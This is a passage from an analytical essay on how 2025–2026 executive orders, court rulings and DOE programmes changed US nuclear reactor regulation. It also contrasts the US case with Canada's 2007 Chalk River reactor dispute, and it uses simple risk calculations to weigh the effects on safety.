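| Contested hearings | 3 March 2026 | 3 March 2026 | 30 October 2026 |
| Designs tested by the DOE or the military | 9 April | 2 April | 22 October 2026 |
| Microreactors | 23 March | 1 May | expected 26 January 2027 |
| Plant security | 18 May | 26 June | expected 12 January 2027 |
| Environmental reviews | 9 April | 7 July | expected 8 February 2027 |
| Radiation protection | 30 April | 15 July | expected 17 February 2027 |
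| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | 20 April | 16 July | expected 26 February 2027 |

The Alliance's list contains 28 rules under the order. Nine were final by 23 November 2026:

- legal practice and procedure (26 November 2025);
- expiry dates for certain regulations, called the Sunset Rule (8 January 2026);
- freedom of information (6 March);
- an expiry date for the requirement to assess aircraft crashes (8 April);
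- mandatory hearings (15 April);
- foreign ownership of reactors (5 June);
- fees (16 June);
- designs tested by the DOE or the military (22 October);
- contested hearings (30 October).

The last two had not yet taken effect on 23 November, because each had to wait 30 days after publication. The list also gives dates between July and September for three minor rules, on exports, exemptions for some materials licences, and the NRC's committees and security clearances. If the NRC met those dates, 12 rules were final on time. The ACRS rule came out on 17 November but will not take effect before February. The other 15 rules had been delayed until 2027, the last of them until October.

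The NRC finished the easier rules first. Most of the nine concern procedure, fees or paperwork. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes the rule of 22 October as the first major change to reactor regulations that the agency completed under the order, which Trump had signed 17 months earlier. The NRC had finished another large set of licensing rules, for reactors of any type, in March 2026, but Congress had required those in 2019.

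The delay is mildly reassuring. Nieh explained in May that the staff had to read public comments, revise the drafts and send them through White House review. An agency that put the deadline above everything else could have cut short the reading and revision.

The public got less flexibility on deadlines than the NRC did. At least six comment periods closed in August 2026. Two of them, on radiation and on a 553-page reactor licensing proposal, closed on 31 August, according to Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. People at a public meeting on the radiation proposal complained that they had too little time, and the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT, 2026) reported that the NRC had refused to extend the deadline. The NRC had already delayed publishing that proposal by 11 weeks.

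### Hearings, advisers and inspectors

Three of the changes affect people who might notice something the licensing staff missed. The October rule on contested hearings creates standard, focused and expedited tracks. According to Newsroom America, hearings had often taken years, and the NRC now expects most cases to take about a year and the simplest about six months. Each hearing notice will give a completion date.

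Starting hearings during the staff's technical review could help opponents, because an objection is more useful before the staff have reached their conclusions. It could also hurt opponents, who may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's safety findings. The rule does not change the standards an applicant must meet.

The NRC published its rule on the ACRS as a direct final rule, a shortcut for changes it considers uncontroversial. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives "significant adverse comments" by 17 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). If it does, an identical proposed rule, published the same day, goes through the ordinary process. The agency had originally called the measure a "rescission" of the committee's functions.

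*The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026) is the fullest account of the rule, though it comes from an investment newsletter that favours deregulation. It reports that the committee will no longer automatically review licence renewals, of which the NRC expects 85. The committee will also need the commissioners' approval to start general safety studies, and its reports must leave out plant security, routine radiation protection and off-site emergency planning. It will still review the construction permits and operating licences that the Atomic Energy Act requires it to.

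Gayed reports an NRC estimate that dropping the committee's review saves 87.5 hours per renewal, about two weeks of one person's work. That saving looks small, but Gayed argues that delay was the bigger problem, because each round with the committee added months. The ACRS's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change and told Newsroom America that it reflects the committee's mission.

A routine renewal may well not need two sets of experts. The limit on studies the committee starts itself is harder to justify. Its doubts about containment in 1966 applied to far more plants than the ones it was reviewing. If the committee needs permission to pursue such doubts, commissioners with a deadline to meet may not give it.

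Trump also ordered the NRC to revise its inspection programme, the Reactor Oversight Process, to reduce "unnecessary burdens". The agency reported in May that it had "rebalanced" the programme to match inspection to the industry's actual safety performance. In practice, inspection is lighter, on the grounds that plants have been running well.

The weakness of this reasoning is that the record of good performance comes partly from the inspections. Suppose a plant has a hidden defect, and each inspection has a 5 percent chance of finding it. The chance that at least one of *n* inspections finds it is

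1 − 0.95^*n*

or 64 percent for 20 inspections and 46 percent for 12. If the NRC cut inspections from 20 to 12, it would find over a quarter fewer defects even though the plants were no safer, and the falling number could then seem to justify further cuts. Inspectors could offset some of this by concentrating on the equipment that matters most. But inspectors missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse under a programme that already chose its samples by risk.

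### The dispute over low doses

The NRC limits a nuclear worker to 5 rem of radiation a year, where a rem is a measure of dose that reflects the harm done to the body. For the public, the limit from licensed activities is 0.1 rem. The ALARA rule requires companies to keep doses as far below these limits as they reasonably can. It follows from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose carries some risk and that the extra risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose:

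extra risk = *k* × dose

One of the NRC's proposals gives an idea of *k*. The agency wants to raise its control level for radioactive releases from a site from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. Over 70 years these add up to 0.7 and 1.75 rem. With *k* at about 0.05 fatal cancers per 100 people per rem,

0.05 × 0.7 ≈ 0.04 extra deaths per 100 people

0.05 × 1.75 ≈ 0.09 extra deaths per 100 people

These match the NRC's estimates as reported in Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

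Nobody can check numbers this small directly, because about 20 in every 100 Americans die of solid cancers anyway. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a difference *d* when the normal rate is *p*:

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

With *p* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.0009, researchers would have to follow about 3.2 million exposed people and 3.2 million others until they died. They would also have to account for differences in smoking, diet and other causes of cancer. Scientists therefore estimate low-dose risks mainly by extending the line down from higher doses, including those received by atomic bomb survivors.

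Trump's order says the linear model lacks a sound scientific basis. It cites as an irrational result the requirement that plants guard against radiation below natural levels. Supporters of change can point out that cells repair some radiation damage, so a small dose may do less harm per rem than a large one. They object even more to the way ALARA works in practice. The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, argues that companies often minimise doses instead of balancing costs and benefits, which "can lead to more harm than benefit". *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) quotes both this view and the opposing one. Chanese Forté of the Union of Concerned Scientists attributed the proposed changes to the "whims of the executive branch" and the interests of companies that would profit from weaker rules.

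Recent evidence mostly supports the linear model. Two large studies of radiation workers, the International Nuclear Workers Study and the Million Person Study, have so far found that the risk of some cancers rises roughly linearly with total dose, even at low doses. A 2020 review of low-dose research concluded that if a safe threshold exists, it is no higher than 1 rem, well below the annual limit for workers.

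In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC largely agreed with the critics about the science. It called the linear model "the most appropriate available consensus model" and found that the evidence did not support a safe threshold for cancer. It kept the basic dose limits but proposed to remove ALARA from its regulations, as Trump wanted.

In 2021 the agency rejected petitions to drop ALARA, explaining that the principle required only reasonable precautions. It still reads ALARA that way, but it now argues that companies and inspectors have come to treat any available reduction in dose as compulsory, "without a reasonable stopping point".

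Under the replacement, precautions increase as expected doses rise. The NRC's examples are radiation training above 0.1 rem a year and individual monitoring above 0.5. Below the legal limit, a company could decline a precaution that costs too much for the dose it prevents. The proposal suggests $5,200 per person-rem as a threshold. If shielding would spare ten workers 1 rem each, the company would have to consider it at a price of up to $52,000. Since 1 rem carries about a 0.0005 chance of a fatal cancer on the linear model, the threshold implies

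$5,200 ÷ 0.0005 = $10.4 million per death prevented

That is in the range American agencies commonly use, so the principle is reasonable.

Even so, removing ALARA would make the dose limits much more important, and they are not especially strict. Workers who received 5 rem every year for 40 years would each accumulate 200 rem, which by the same arithmetic would cause about ten extra fatal cancers per 100 workers. Doses near that high are rare, partly because companies have followed ALARA for decades. The NRC also wants to let workers receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if their five-year average stays below it, and it sets no lifetime limit.

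Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, supports graded precautions but told Nuclear News that she doesn't see how the NRC can extend the annual limit without considering lifetime exposure. She would require individual monitoring from 0.1 rem and worries that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses. Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University thought the agency had responded well to the order, though it had not acknowledged key studies supporting the linear model.

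The NRC estimates that the whole industry would save only $9.53 million a year. Even if none went to hospitals and other users of radioactive material, that would be about $100,000 for each of the country's 90-odd reactors. Bahadori pointed out that companies could lose the savings if workers demanded more pay for higher doses. The NRC could not quantify every benefit, but its estimate gives little support to the idea that ALARA has been a major obstacle to nuclear power.

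In the proposal, the NRC also lists global competition in energy-intensive technologies such as AI among its reasons for urgent action. That competition might affect how much risk a country chooses to accept, but it has no place in a scientific assessment because it is not evidence about what a given dose does to the human body.

### Long-prepared reform or haste

Nieh rejects the charge of haste. "We are not rushing our work," he told reporters in May 2026, adding that people had discussed the ideas behind the rules "for a very, very long time". There is good evidence of that long discussion. The NRC opened its file on the low-level waste rule in 2011, and critics petitioned against ALARA in 2015. But long discussion does not always favour a change. The NRC had examined those petitions and rejected them, and the new factor in 2025 was the president's order.

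Maria Korsnick, who leads the Nuclear Energy Institute, argues that efficiency "often enhances safety" because it keeps reviewers focused on the most important questions. This can be true, since the NRC's reviewers have limited time and hours spent on a trivial pipe are not available for the cooling system. A fixed deadline is less likely to enhance safety, because the 18 months apply to reactors of any type and unfamiliar designs take longest to understand.

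Some critics support faster licensing but object to how the agency is pursuing it. Patrick White of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, told a Senate subcommittee that the NRC had stopped publishing all of its commissioners' votes. He said he trusted the agency but wanted to be able to verify its work. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign warned that the orders had added uncertainty for an agency already coping with rapid changes in the law. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in a September 2026 report that the orders had "compromised the political independence" of the NRC, which Nieh denies.

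The claim that safety standards have not changed is accurate but incomplete. The NRC has kept adequate protection as its legal test and 5 rem as the annual dose limit for workers, but it is reducing several of the margins and checks around those standards through lighter inspections, a narrower role for the ACRS and a higher control level for radioactive releases. Each change may be harmless by itself, but the combined effect of all the NRC's revisions is more important. In September, Senate appropriators asked whether the agency had studied that effect.

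### What a clean record would prove

No American reactor has had a severe accident since the order, but that is almost no evidence about its effect on safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 reactors each have a one in 10,000 chance of a severe accident per year. The chance that none of them has an accident in *t* years is

*e*^(−100 × *t*/10,000) = *e*^(−0.01*t*)

The chance of no accident over 18 months is 98.5 percent. If the new policies immediately doubled the danger at every plant, it would still be 97 percent. Over ten years the figures would be 90 and 82 percent, so even a decade without an accident would be little evidence of whether the danger had doubled. The policies will mostly affect reactors that companies have yet to build, so any mistakes in reviewing them may not matter until the 2030s.

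Licensing times show only that the NRC has become faster. Researchers could learn more by checking what the staff stopped doing to save time. If the staff asked fewer questions about the Robinson renewal than about earlier ones, independent engineers could review the questions the staff left out and judge whether any of them mattered.

How the NRC handles a difficult application would be the most informative sign, as the NRA's refusal of Tsuruga 2 was in Japan. If the NRC refused a diligent applicant, or took more than 18 months because a safety problem was unresolved, that would show that Nieh's assurance holds under pressure.

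Enforcement against the newly licensed companies is another test. In November 2026 the NRC issued an order to TRISO-X, which had received the first TRISO fuel factory licence, over the structure that supports one of its buildings. The order made the company's promised corrections legally binding but did not impose a fine. The agency settled the case through private mediation, and Bureaucracy Times points out that this left a less detailed public record of what went wrong than a contested case would have.

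## Presidential control of the commissioners and the Energy Department's separate route

NRC commissioners in effect lost their protection from dismissal in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled on a similar agency. President Trump can now dismiss the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, for keeping his promise to exceed the 18-month licensing deadline when safety requires it. Before the ruling, White House officials were already reviewing the NRC's draft rules, and DOE was approving experimental reactors that would normally have needed NRC approval. None of this required changing the NRC's own safety standards.

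### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

On 13 June 2025, three weeks after Trump signed Order 14300, the NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson received an email that ended his position "effective immediately" and gave no reason. Trump had appointed him in 2020, and President Biden had made him chairman the next year, according to NOTUS. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Her reason is not among the grounds for removal in the 1974 Act, which are inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance. ProPublica reports that Hanson had spoken out about the importance of the agency's independence.

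Some supporters of nuclear power objected too. The American Nuclear Society (2025) warned that removing commissioners arbitrarily "creates regulatory uncertainty" and could delay new reactors. A company may need decades to recover the cost of a plant, so it has reason to want a licence that the next president's appointees will also respect.

Earlier presidents had used a milder version of the same power. They could always choose which commissioner was chairman, but a demoted chairman kept his vote. ANS recounts that Ronald Reagan replaced the chairman in 1981, which people saw as a reaction to slow licensing after Three Mile Island. Barack Obama did the same in 2009, and many linked it to his wish to end the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste project. Trump demoted Hanson in January 2025, then dismissed him in June, which also took away his vote.

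David Wright's term as a commissioner expired on 30 June, and the Senate did not confirm him for another until 28 July, along party lines, according to Axios (2025). Annie Caputo resigned at the end of July, leaving three commissioners, the minimum legally needed to make decisions. Over the year the agency lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff, including its general counsel, its executive director for operations and many senior technical experts.

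The Senate filled the two empty seats in December 2025 with Nieh and Douglas Weaver, and Trump made Nieh chairman in January. They and Wright form a three-to-two Republican majority over Bradley Crowell and Matthew Marzano. All five were still in office in August 2026, when the NRC's *Affirmation Session* (2026) listed them as present.

The commissioners are experienced, but the president can now dismiss them regardless. Nieh worked at the NRC for more than 20 years and is the first former resident inspector to become a commissioner. He later ran regulatory affairs for Southern Nuclear, and Weaver did the same job at Holtec and Westinghouse. Marzano once operated a reactor. Three of the five commissioners have worked in the industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners since 1975. Industry experience isn't in itself evidence of capture, and someone who has prepared a company's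 safety case may know where its weak points are.

### The Supreme Court and accountability

The decisive case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In March 2025 Trump fired its two Democratic members, one of them Rebecca Slaughter, because keeping them was inconsistent with his priorities. Since 1935 the precedent *Humphrey's Executor* had allowed Congress to protect such officials from being fired without cause. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled it by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

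Chief Justice John Roberts based his argument on the Constitution's grant of executive power to a single elected president. A president cannot carry out every law alone, so other officials use the power on his behalf. Roberts argued that a president who can't remove those officials can't answer for what they do. When the president is in charge, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Roberts also argued that independent agencies are still subject to politics, because they become more subservient to Congress.

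Protection from dismissal did not help the NRC's commissioners in 1998, when Senator Pete Domenici pressured them by threatening their budget.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, listed nuclear energy first among the matters that Congress and presidents had kept at a distance from party politics. She accepted that accountability was valuable but argued that stability and impartiality were too, and that Congress should decide how to balance them. Presidents already influenced independent agencies through the choice of chairman and the budget. She argued that other safeguards would lose much of their force without protection from dismissal. A law can reserve seats for the opposing party, but a president can fire the people in them and leave the seats empty. The FTC, for example, had only two commissioners left, both Republicans.

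She also accused the majority of a "bait and switch", saying that Congress had given these agencies great power on the Court's assurance that presidents would not fully control it. To take the power back, Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, acknowledged the same difficulty and proposed that courts limit how much lawmaking and judging any agency may do.

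Roberts's accountability argument is weaker for reactors than for consumer law because a nuclear accident may come long after the decision that caused it. Suppose a reactor runs for 60 years with a steady yearly risk, and the president who hurried its licence has two years left in office when it starts. The share of the risk that falls after he leaves is

58 ÷ 60 ≈ 97 percent

A president can claim credit for a new plant at once, but voters will probably never have a chance to punish him for an accident there. The old system did not solve this problem, since commissioners with five-year terms also leave long before a plant's 60 years of operation end. But it gave them less reason to hurry, because their jobs did not depend on pleasing someone who wanted reactors before the next election.

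### What is left of the NRC's protection

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook on the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while she challenges her dismissal. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the majority reasoned that the founders feared political manipulation of money and that the first two national banks were also independent of the president.

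The fear behind that exception could also apply to reactors. A president might want a plant running before an election for much the same reasons he might want low interest rates. But the Court relied on the history of central banking, and Congress created the NRC only in 1974. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) calls the idea that *Cook* protects the NRC an "empty hope".

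The Court did not rule on the NRC's removal clause, which is still in the statute. But the clause allows removal on the same three grounds as the FTC's, and the NRC writes binding rules, enforces them and decides cases, which are the kinds of work Roberts called executive. Sotomayor named the NRC among the agencies now likely to come under full presidential control. A dismissed commissioner could argue that the NRC is different, but would probably lose.

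The rest of the law probably survives, because in earlier cases the Court struck out an invalid removal clause and left the rest of the statute in place. If it does so again, the Senate must still confirm commissioners, no more than three can belong to one party, and licences must still meet the standard of adequate protection. But staggered terms have lost much of their purpose. One term ends each June, as Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission* (2026) explains. A new president therefore used to wait about two and a half years to fill three seats, unless someone left early, but can now empty those seats on his first day.

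The need for a quorum gives a president who wants licences quickly a practical reason to keep enough commissioners in office. If Trump dismissed both Democrats, only three would remain, and one resignation would then stop the commission from voting.

The Regulatory Review argues that a nuclear accident is now more likely unless courts, companies, insurers and Congress do more. Nobody can measure this prediction yet, but the argument about courts is useful. Since the 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright*, judges have had to decide what a statute means without deferring to an agency. A president therefore can't make "adequate protection" mean whatever suits him. Courts are less useful when the dispute is about how a pump behaves in a flood, and they usually act only after the agency has issued the licence.

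Insurers could charge careless operators more, as the Regulatory Review also suggests. But the Price-Anderson Act limits the industry's liability, so premiums would reflect only part of the damage from a very large accident.

### White House review of draft rules

Trump had begun to control the NRC's rules before he dismissed Hanson. In February 2025 he signed Executive Order 14215, which requires independent agencies to send significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), as ordinary departments have had to do since 1993. The NRC now sends OIRA a draft before it asks for public comments, and the final version afterwards. If the NRC and the reviewers can't agree, the president decides, according to E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*.

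The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026) gives an average review time of 66 days. That figure covers all 20 reviews on its list, including eight still unfinished on 12 June 2026, so the true average will be longer. The 12 completed reviews averaged 64 days, but a few slow ones raised that average, and half took 37 days or less.

| Rule | Stage | Days in review |
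|---|---|---|
| Reactor designs tested by DOE or the military | Proposal | 11 |
| Licensing of reactors of any type | Final | 26 |
| Microreactors | Proposal | 56 |
| Exclusions from environmental review | Final | 140 |
| Fusion machines | Proposal | 211 |
| Alternatives to credit ratings | Final | 277, unfinished |

Reviewers were getting faster, so the 11 days for DOE-tested designs may not reflect political favour. The three completed reviews that began in 2025 took between 117 and 211 days, while the nine that began and finished in early 2026 averaged 33. Fusion companies had waited a long time for a rule that would regulate fusion separately from ordinary reactors, which suggests that White House review doesn't always help the industry.

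The loss of public information is a more serious problem. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, the NRC no longer publishes the draft proposals that staff send to the commissioners, the draft final rules, or the commissioners' votes on either. Stephen Burns, a former NRC chairman, told E&E News that the review had "led to less transparency". The NRC still publishes some other votes, including one on changes to its inspection programme in *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2026 Commission Papers* (2026).

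A published vote shows outsiders when an expert disagreed, even if he was outvoted. In Japan in 2023, anyone could see that Akira Ishiwatari had voted against longer reactor lifetimes and read his reasons. In 1956, the AEC's majority kept Thomas Murray's vote against the Fermi permit out of its press release. If a commissioner opposes a reactor safety rule now, the NRC's voting records may not show it to the public.

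There is a reasonable case for letting the White House review rules, because someone should compare the costs of different agencies' rules and voters did not elect the NRC's commissioners. In *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (2026), Acharya reports Nieh's defence of the agency's autonomy at an energy conference that June. Nieh is right that a regulator can consult other officials and still make its own decisions. But Order 14215 goes beyond consultation by giving the president the final decision in a dispute.

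### Reports of a "rubber stamp"

Officials also pressured the NRC in private. According to E&E News' *DOGE told regulator to ‘rubber stamp’ nuclear*, Adam Blake of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) met the NRC's chairman and senior staff in May 2025. Three people with knowledge of the meeting said Blake told the NRC officials to expect to give "rubber stamp" approval to reactors that DOE or the military had tested. Wright, then chairman, assured senators that he would preserve the NRC's independence. He also acknowledged that someone affiliated with DOGE was working at the NRC but reported to nobody there, according to a letter from the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2025).

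The evidence for Blake's remark comes from unnamed witnesses. The evidence about Seth Cohen, a government lawyer, is stronger because ProPublica reviewed records of what he said. At a meeting in Idaho, he told people to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". DOE made him its chief counsel for nuclear policy that November.

Neither report shows that an NRC engineer approved anything against his own judgement. Cohen may have been boasting, but the companies' representatives would still have heard from him that they had little reason to fear the NRC, and Hanson's dismissal made his claim more believable.

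### The Reactor Pilot Program

In May 2025 Trump also signed Executive Order 14301, which directed DOE to approve at least three experimental reactors, with the goal of having them running by 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence. DOE approval lets these reactors bypass the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. DOE had long approved a small number of experimental reactors on government property, and its new Reactor Pilot Program extended that practice to a larger group of commercially designed reactors, some of them outside its national laboratories.

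DOE chose ten companies and gave them a quick decision but no money. A DOE official told them that the programme was "not a funding opportunity", according to Michigan Public (2026). Cohen, who was helping to carry out the orders, said the government's job was to stop being "a barrier".

DOE then rewrote its safety and security rules for the reactors. It shared the new versions with the companies but did not tell the public they existed. NPR obtained copies and reported on them in January 2026. DOE described early copies as part of an "iterative effort", but the copies NPR had seen were marked "Approved" on their covers. In February, after a freedom of information request, DOE told NPR that it had put the rules on a public website.

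NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) counts 750 pages removed, about two-thirds of the total. That implies an original length of

750 ÷ (2/3) ≈ 1,125 pages

DOE also loosened protections for groundwater and exempted the reactors from environmental reviews. It cut hundreds of pages on training guards and securing nuclear material, though a page count is crude evidence of weaker safeguards, since old rules accumulate repetition and a small reactor may not need the same guards as a weapons plant. DOE says that the rules it cut were unnecessary and that it has maintained safety and security standards. It took no public comments, so nobody outside the department and the ten companies could challenge that claim before it applied the new rules.

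The companies' early access is the sort of evidence of capture that Carpenter and Moss would want, but their test also requires showing what the companies asked for and that DOE weakened a protection as a result. The president set the goal and the date himself, so the programme looks more like political override than capture.

DOE also had a conflict of interest. Its leaders had promised the president that reactors would be running by a public deadline, and its own officials decided whether each one was safe to start. The AEC had been in the same position with the Fermi reactor, though DOE's reactors were much smaller.

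### Four reactors by the Fourth of July

Four reactors met the deadline:

| Reactor | Company | Date in 2026 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | 18 June | Emery County, Utah |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | 4 July | Idaho National Laboratory |

Unity belonged to a newer DOE programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). The other three reactors were from the pilot programme, which therefore met its target of three, though only on the last day. Aalo's president said the company went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months (U.S. Department of Energy, *Department of Energy Celebrates Fourth Criticality Ahead of July 4th Goal*, 2026).

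All four achieved what engineers call zero-power criticality. When an atom of uranium splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. Let *k* be the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. After *n* generations, a starting number *N*₀ becomes

*N* = *N*₀ × *k*^*n*

A reactor is critical when *k* is exactly 1 and the reaction neither grows nor dies away. After 1,000 generations, 37 percent of the neutrons are left if *k* is 0.999, and there are 2.7 times as many as at the start if *k* is 1.001.

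A reactor can hold *k* at 1 while giving off a few watts or a billion, so a critical reactor isn't necessarily producing useful power. In a zero-power test, operators keep the reaction so weak that the fuel barely warms up. They can check whether they calculated the amount of fuel correctly and whether the controls affect the reaction as expected. These checks are necessary, and a mistake at this stage would be serious.

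The test says very little about cooling, though, and many of the worst accidents have been failures of cooling. Just after shutdown, a reactor that has been running for some time still gives off roughly 6 percent of its previous heat. For a reactor that was producing 1 megawatt, that is

0.06 × 1,000,000 = 60,000 watts

After a test at 10 watts, the same calculation gives less than 1 watt of heat, and the reactor hardly needs cooling. Such a test also can't show how the fuel behaves when hot, so it would not have revealed the bowing fuel rods in the AEC's small Idaho breeder.

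The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Celebrates First Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026) nevertheless overstates the result of the Mark-0 test by claiming that it "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". Two weeks later, the department's *Department of Energy Celebrates Second Advanced Reactor Achieving Criticality* (2026) more accurately described criticality as something a reactor must achieve before it can generate power. Valar had gone further by the end of June, when its reactor was producing tens of kilowatts of heat in a tentlike building in the Utah desert.

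Supporters had good reasons to celebrate. Nick Touran, an engineer at a company outside the programme, told Michigan Public's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) that building small reactors would show whether they had a market, after 40 years of talk. Testing reactors before selling them is also sound practice, and the more cautious members of the ACRS had wanted it for the Fermi reactor.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the race "essentially an exercise in public relations" that took the country back to the 1950s. He is right that the tests did not show the reactors could produce electricity safely and reliably. But a low-power experiment can be useful, and it endangers far fewer people than a power plant. The greater risk is that the NRC will later treat DOE's approval as proof of things DOE did not test.

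### What the NRC may accept from DOE

A company that wants to sell power from one of these designs still needs an NRC licence. In Order 14300, Trump told the NRC to create a faster route for designs that DOE or the military had tested and shown to work safely. He wanted the NRC's reviews to focus "solely on risks that may arise from new applications" rather than revisit risks that the other departments had already addressed.

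The rule the NRC completed on 22 October 2026 is more cautious. Applicants already had to show, by analysis, testing or experience, that new kinds of safety features would work. They can now use information from an earlier DOE or military approval as part of that case, but they must explain how that information meets the NRC's own requirements and address any change in the design, its hazards, its site or the assumptions behind the earlier safety review. Companies applying under the NRC's newer rules for reactors of any type must consider how parts of the plant affect one another and the full range of conditions in which safety equipment has to work.

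A company might test a reactor at a few watts in Idaho and then want to build a 1-megawatt version beside a river in Ohio. It could use the Idaho results to support its calculations of the chain reaction, but it would need other evidence about cooling, hot fuel and floods. Applied this way, the rule saves the staff from repeating good work, and the company still has to prove everything it otherwise would.

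Critics expect the NRC to apply it less carefully. Beyond Nuclear and Nuclear Information and Resource Service's *13 Organizations* (2026) argued that the draft would let designs bypass safety reviews that the Atomic Energy Act requires. In 2025, an NRC spokesman told Axios that the agency's work with DOE was about "cutting red tape, not corners".

The text of the final rule supports the NRC, since the applicant still has to show that the design meets NRC regulations. The critics have a better argument about how officials will apply the rule. NRC reviewers will have to judge evidence that DOE accepted under its shortened rules, and they have lost many senior colleagues who could have helped. A reviewer who rejects DOE's conclusions will also contradict a department that reports to the same president as the NRC's commissioners.

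The NRC has proposed a similar provision for microreactors, in a rule it expects to finish in January 2027. A mistake could spread quickly. Radiant, one of the ten companies in the pilot programme, is building a factory to make about 50 small reactors a year. At that rate, it could sell more reactors of a single design in two years than the 96 reactors now operating in the whole country. All of them would have any design flaw that DOE missed and the NRC did not look for again.

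## What the cases share, with Canada's 2007 reactor dispute as a check

American and Japanese regulators have attracted so much study partly because they failed. Canada's regulator is a useful check on those cases because in 2007 it resisted its government over a research reactor. The government overruled it and dismissed its president, and no accident followed.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) licensed and inspected nuclear sites and had no duty to promote nuclear power. But it reported to the Minister of Natural Resources, who was also responsible for Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state-owned company that ran the reactor. Linda Keen, the CNSC's president, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Natural Resources that she had repeatedly raised this problem with ministers (*Evidence*, 2008).

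### The unconnected pumps

The reactor, NRU, had run at Chalk River in Ontario since 1957. It produced more than half the world's medical isotopes, radioactive materials doctors use to find tumours, blood clots and heart disease. Pumps had to keep water moving through it at all times.

In 2006 the CNSC renewed the reactor's licence, relying on AECL's assurance that seven safety upgrades were complete. One was an emergency power supply for two of the eight main pumps, built to survive an earthquake, but AECL had not connected either pump to it.

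A CNSC inspector noticed the gap in an operating manual on 5 November 2007. Eleven days later the reactor tripped, and CNSC staff let AECL restart it the same day with the pumps still unconnected. AECL shut it down for routine maintenance on 19 November, then decided to keep it shut after learning that the CNSC was preparing a letter against a restart. Keen later stressed that AECL had made this decision itself, but in December she had said that the commission would otherwise have ordered it.

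The consultants that AECL and the CNSC hired to review the affair found both organisations at fault. Talisman International's *Atomic Energy of Canada Limited National Research Universal Reactor Safety System Upgrades* (2008) found that the licence did not clearly require the pump connections. Some CNSC staff had known that the connections were missing but had not told their managers. AECL then alternated between proposing to connect both pumps before restarting and asking to run with one. The CNSC had no procedure for approving a temporary arrangement quickly.

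### Two estimates of the danger

Barclay Howden, a senior CNSC official, compared the options for MPs on 11 December. Connecting one pump would make an accident about 100 times less likely than connecting none, he said, and connecting both would make it about 1,000 times less likely (openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #35 of the 39th Parliament, 2nd session* (2007) has the exchange). In January Keen put the chance of fuel failure with neither pump connected at one in 1,000, against what she called an international standard of one in a million. If these are yearly chances of the same accident, they fit together:

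no pump: 1/1,000

one pump: 1/1,000 ÷ 100 = 1/100,000

two pumps: 1/1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1/1,000,000

By mid-December the practical choice was between one pump and two. Running on one pump for the 120 days that Parliament eventually allowed would have added a risk of

(1/100,000 − 1/1,000,000) × 120/365 ≈ 3 in a million

Keen's alarming comparison with the international standard described the reactor as AECL had been running it before November. The restart the government wanted was about 100 times safer than that, by the regulator's own figures.

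AECL (2008) disputed even the starting figure. It said one in 1,000 was the yearly chance of a severe earthquake directly under the reactor, and that fuel would fail only if the quake also knocked out the grid, the diesel generators and the batteries, and the operators then did nothing for an hour. Even then, it said, the public would receive less than half the radiation of a heart scan. The company also said there was no international standard of one in a million for fuel failure. A newspaper article reposted by The Canadian Nuclear FAQ explains that one in a million was a goal for new reactors and referred to accidents that could seriously harm the public.

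AECL was right that Keen had compared two different kinds of event. But several of the necessary failures it listed could have a single cause. The ordinary backup supplies were not qualified to withstand earthquakes, so one earthquake might disable all of them, as one tsunami later disabled most of the generators at Fukushima Daiichi. The CNSC had not approved AECL's risk analysis, and the two organisations could not agree on how much danger the missing connections added.

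### The isotope shortage

Canadian hospitals gave about 30,000 diagnostic doses of isotopes a week. Most relied on molybdenum-99, which has a half-life of 66 hours, so nobody could stockpile it. The share left after a week is

0.5^(168/66) ≈ 17 percent

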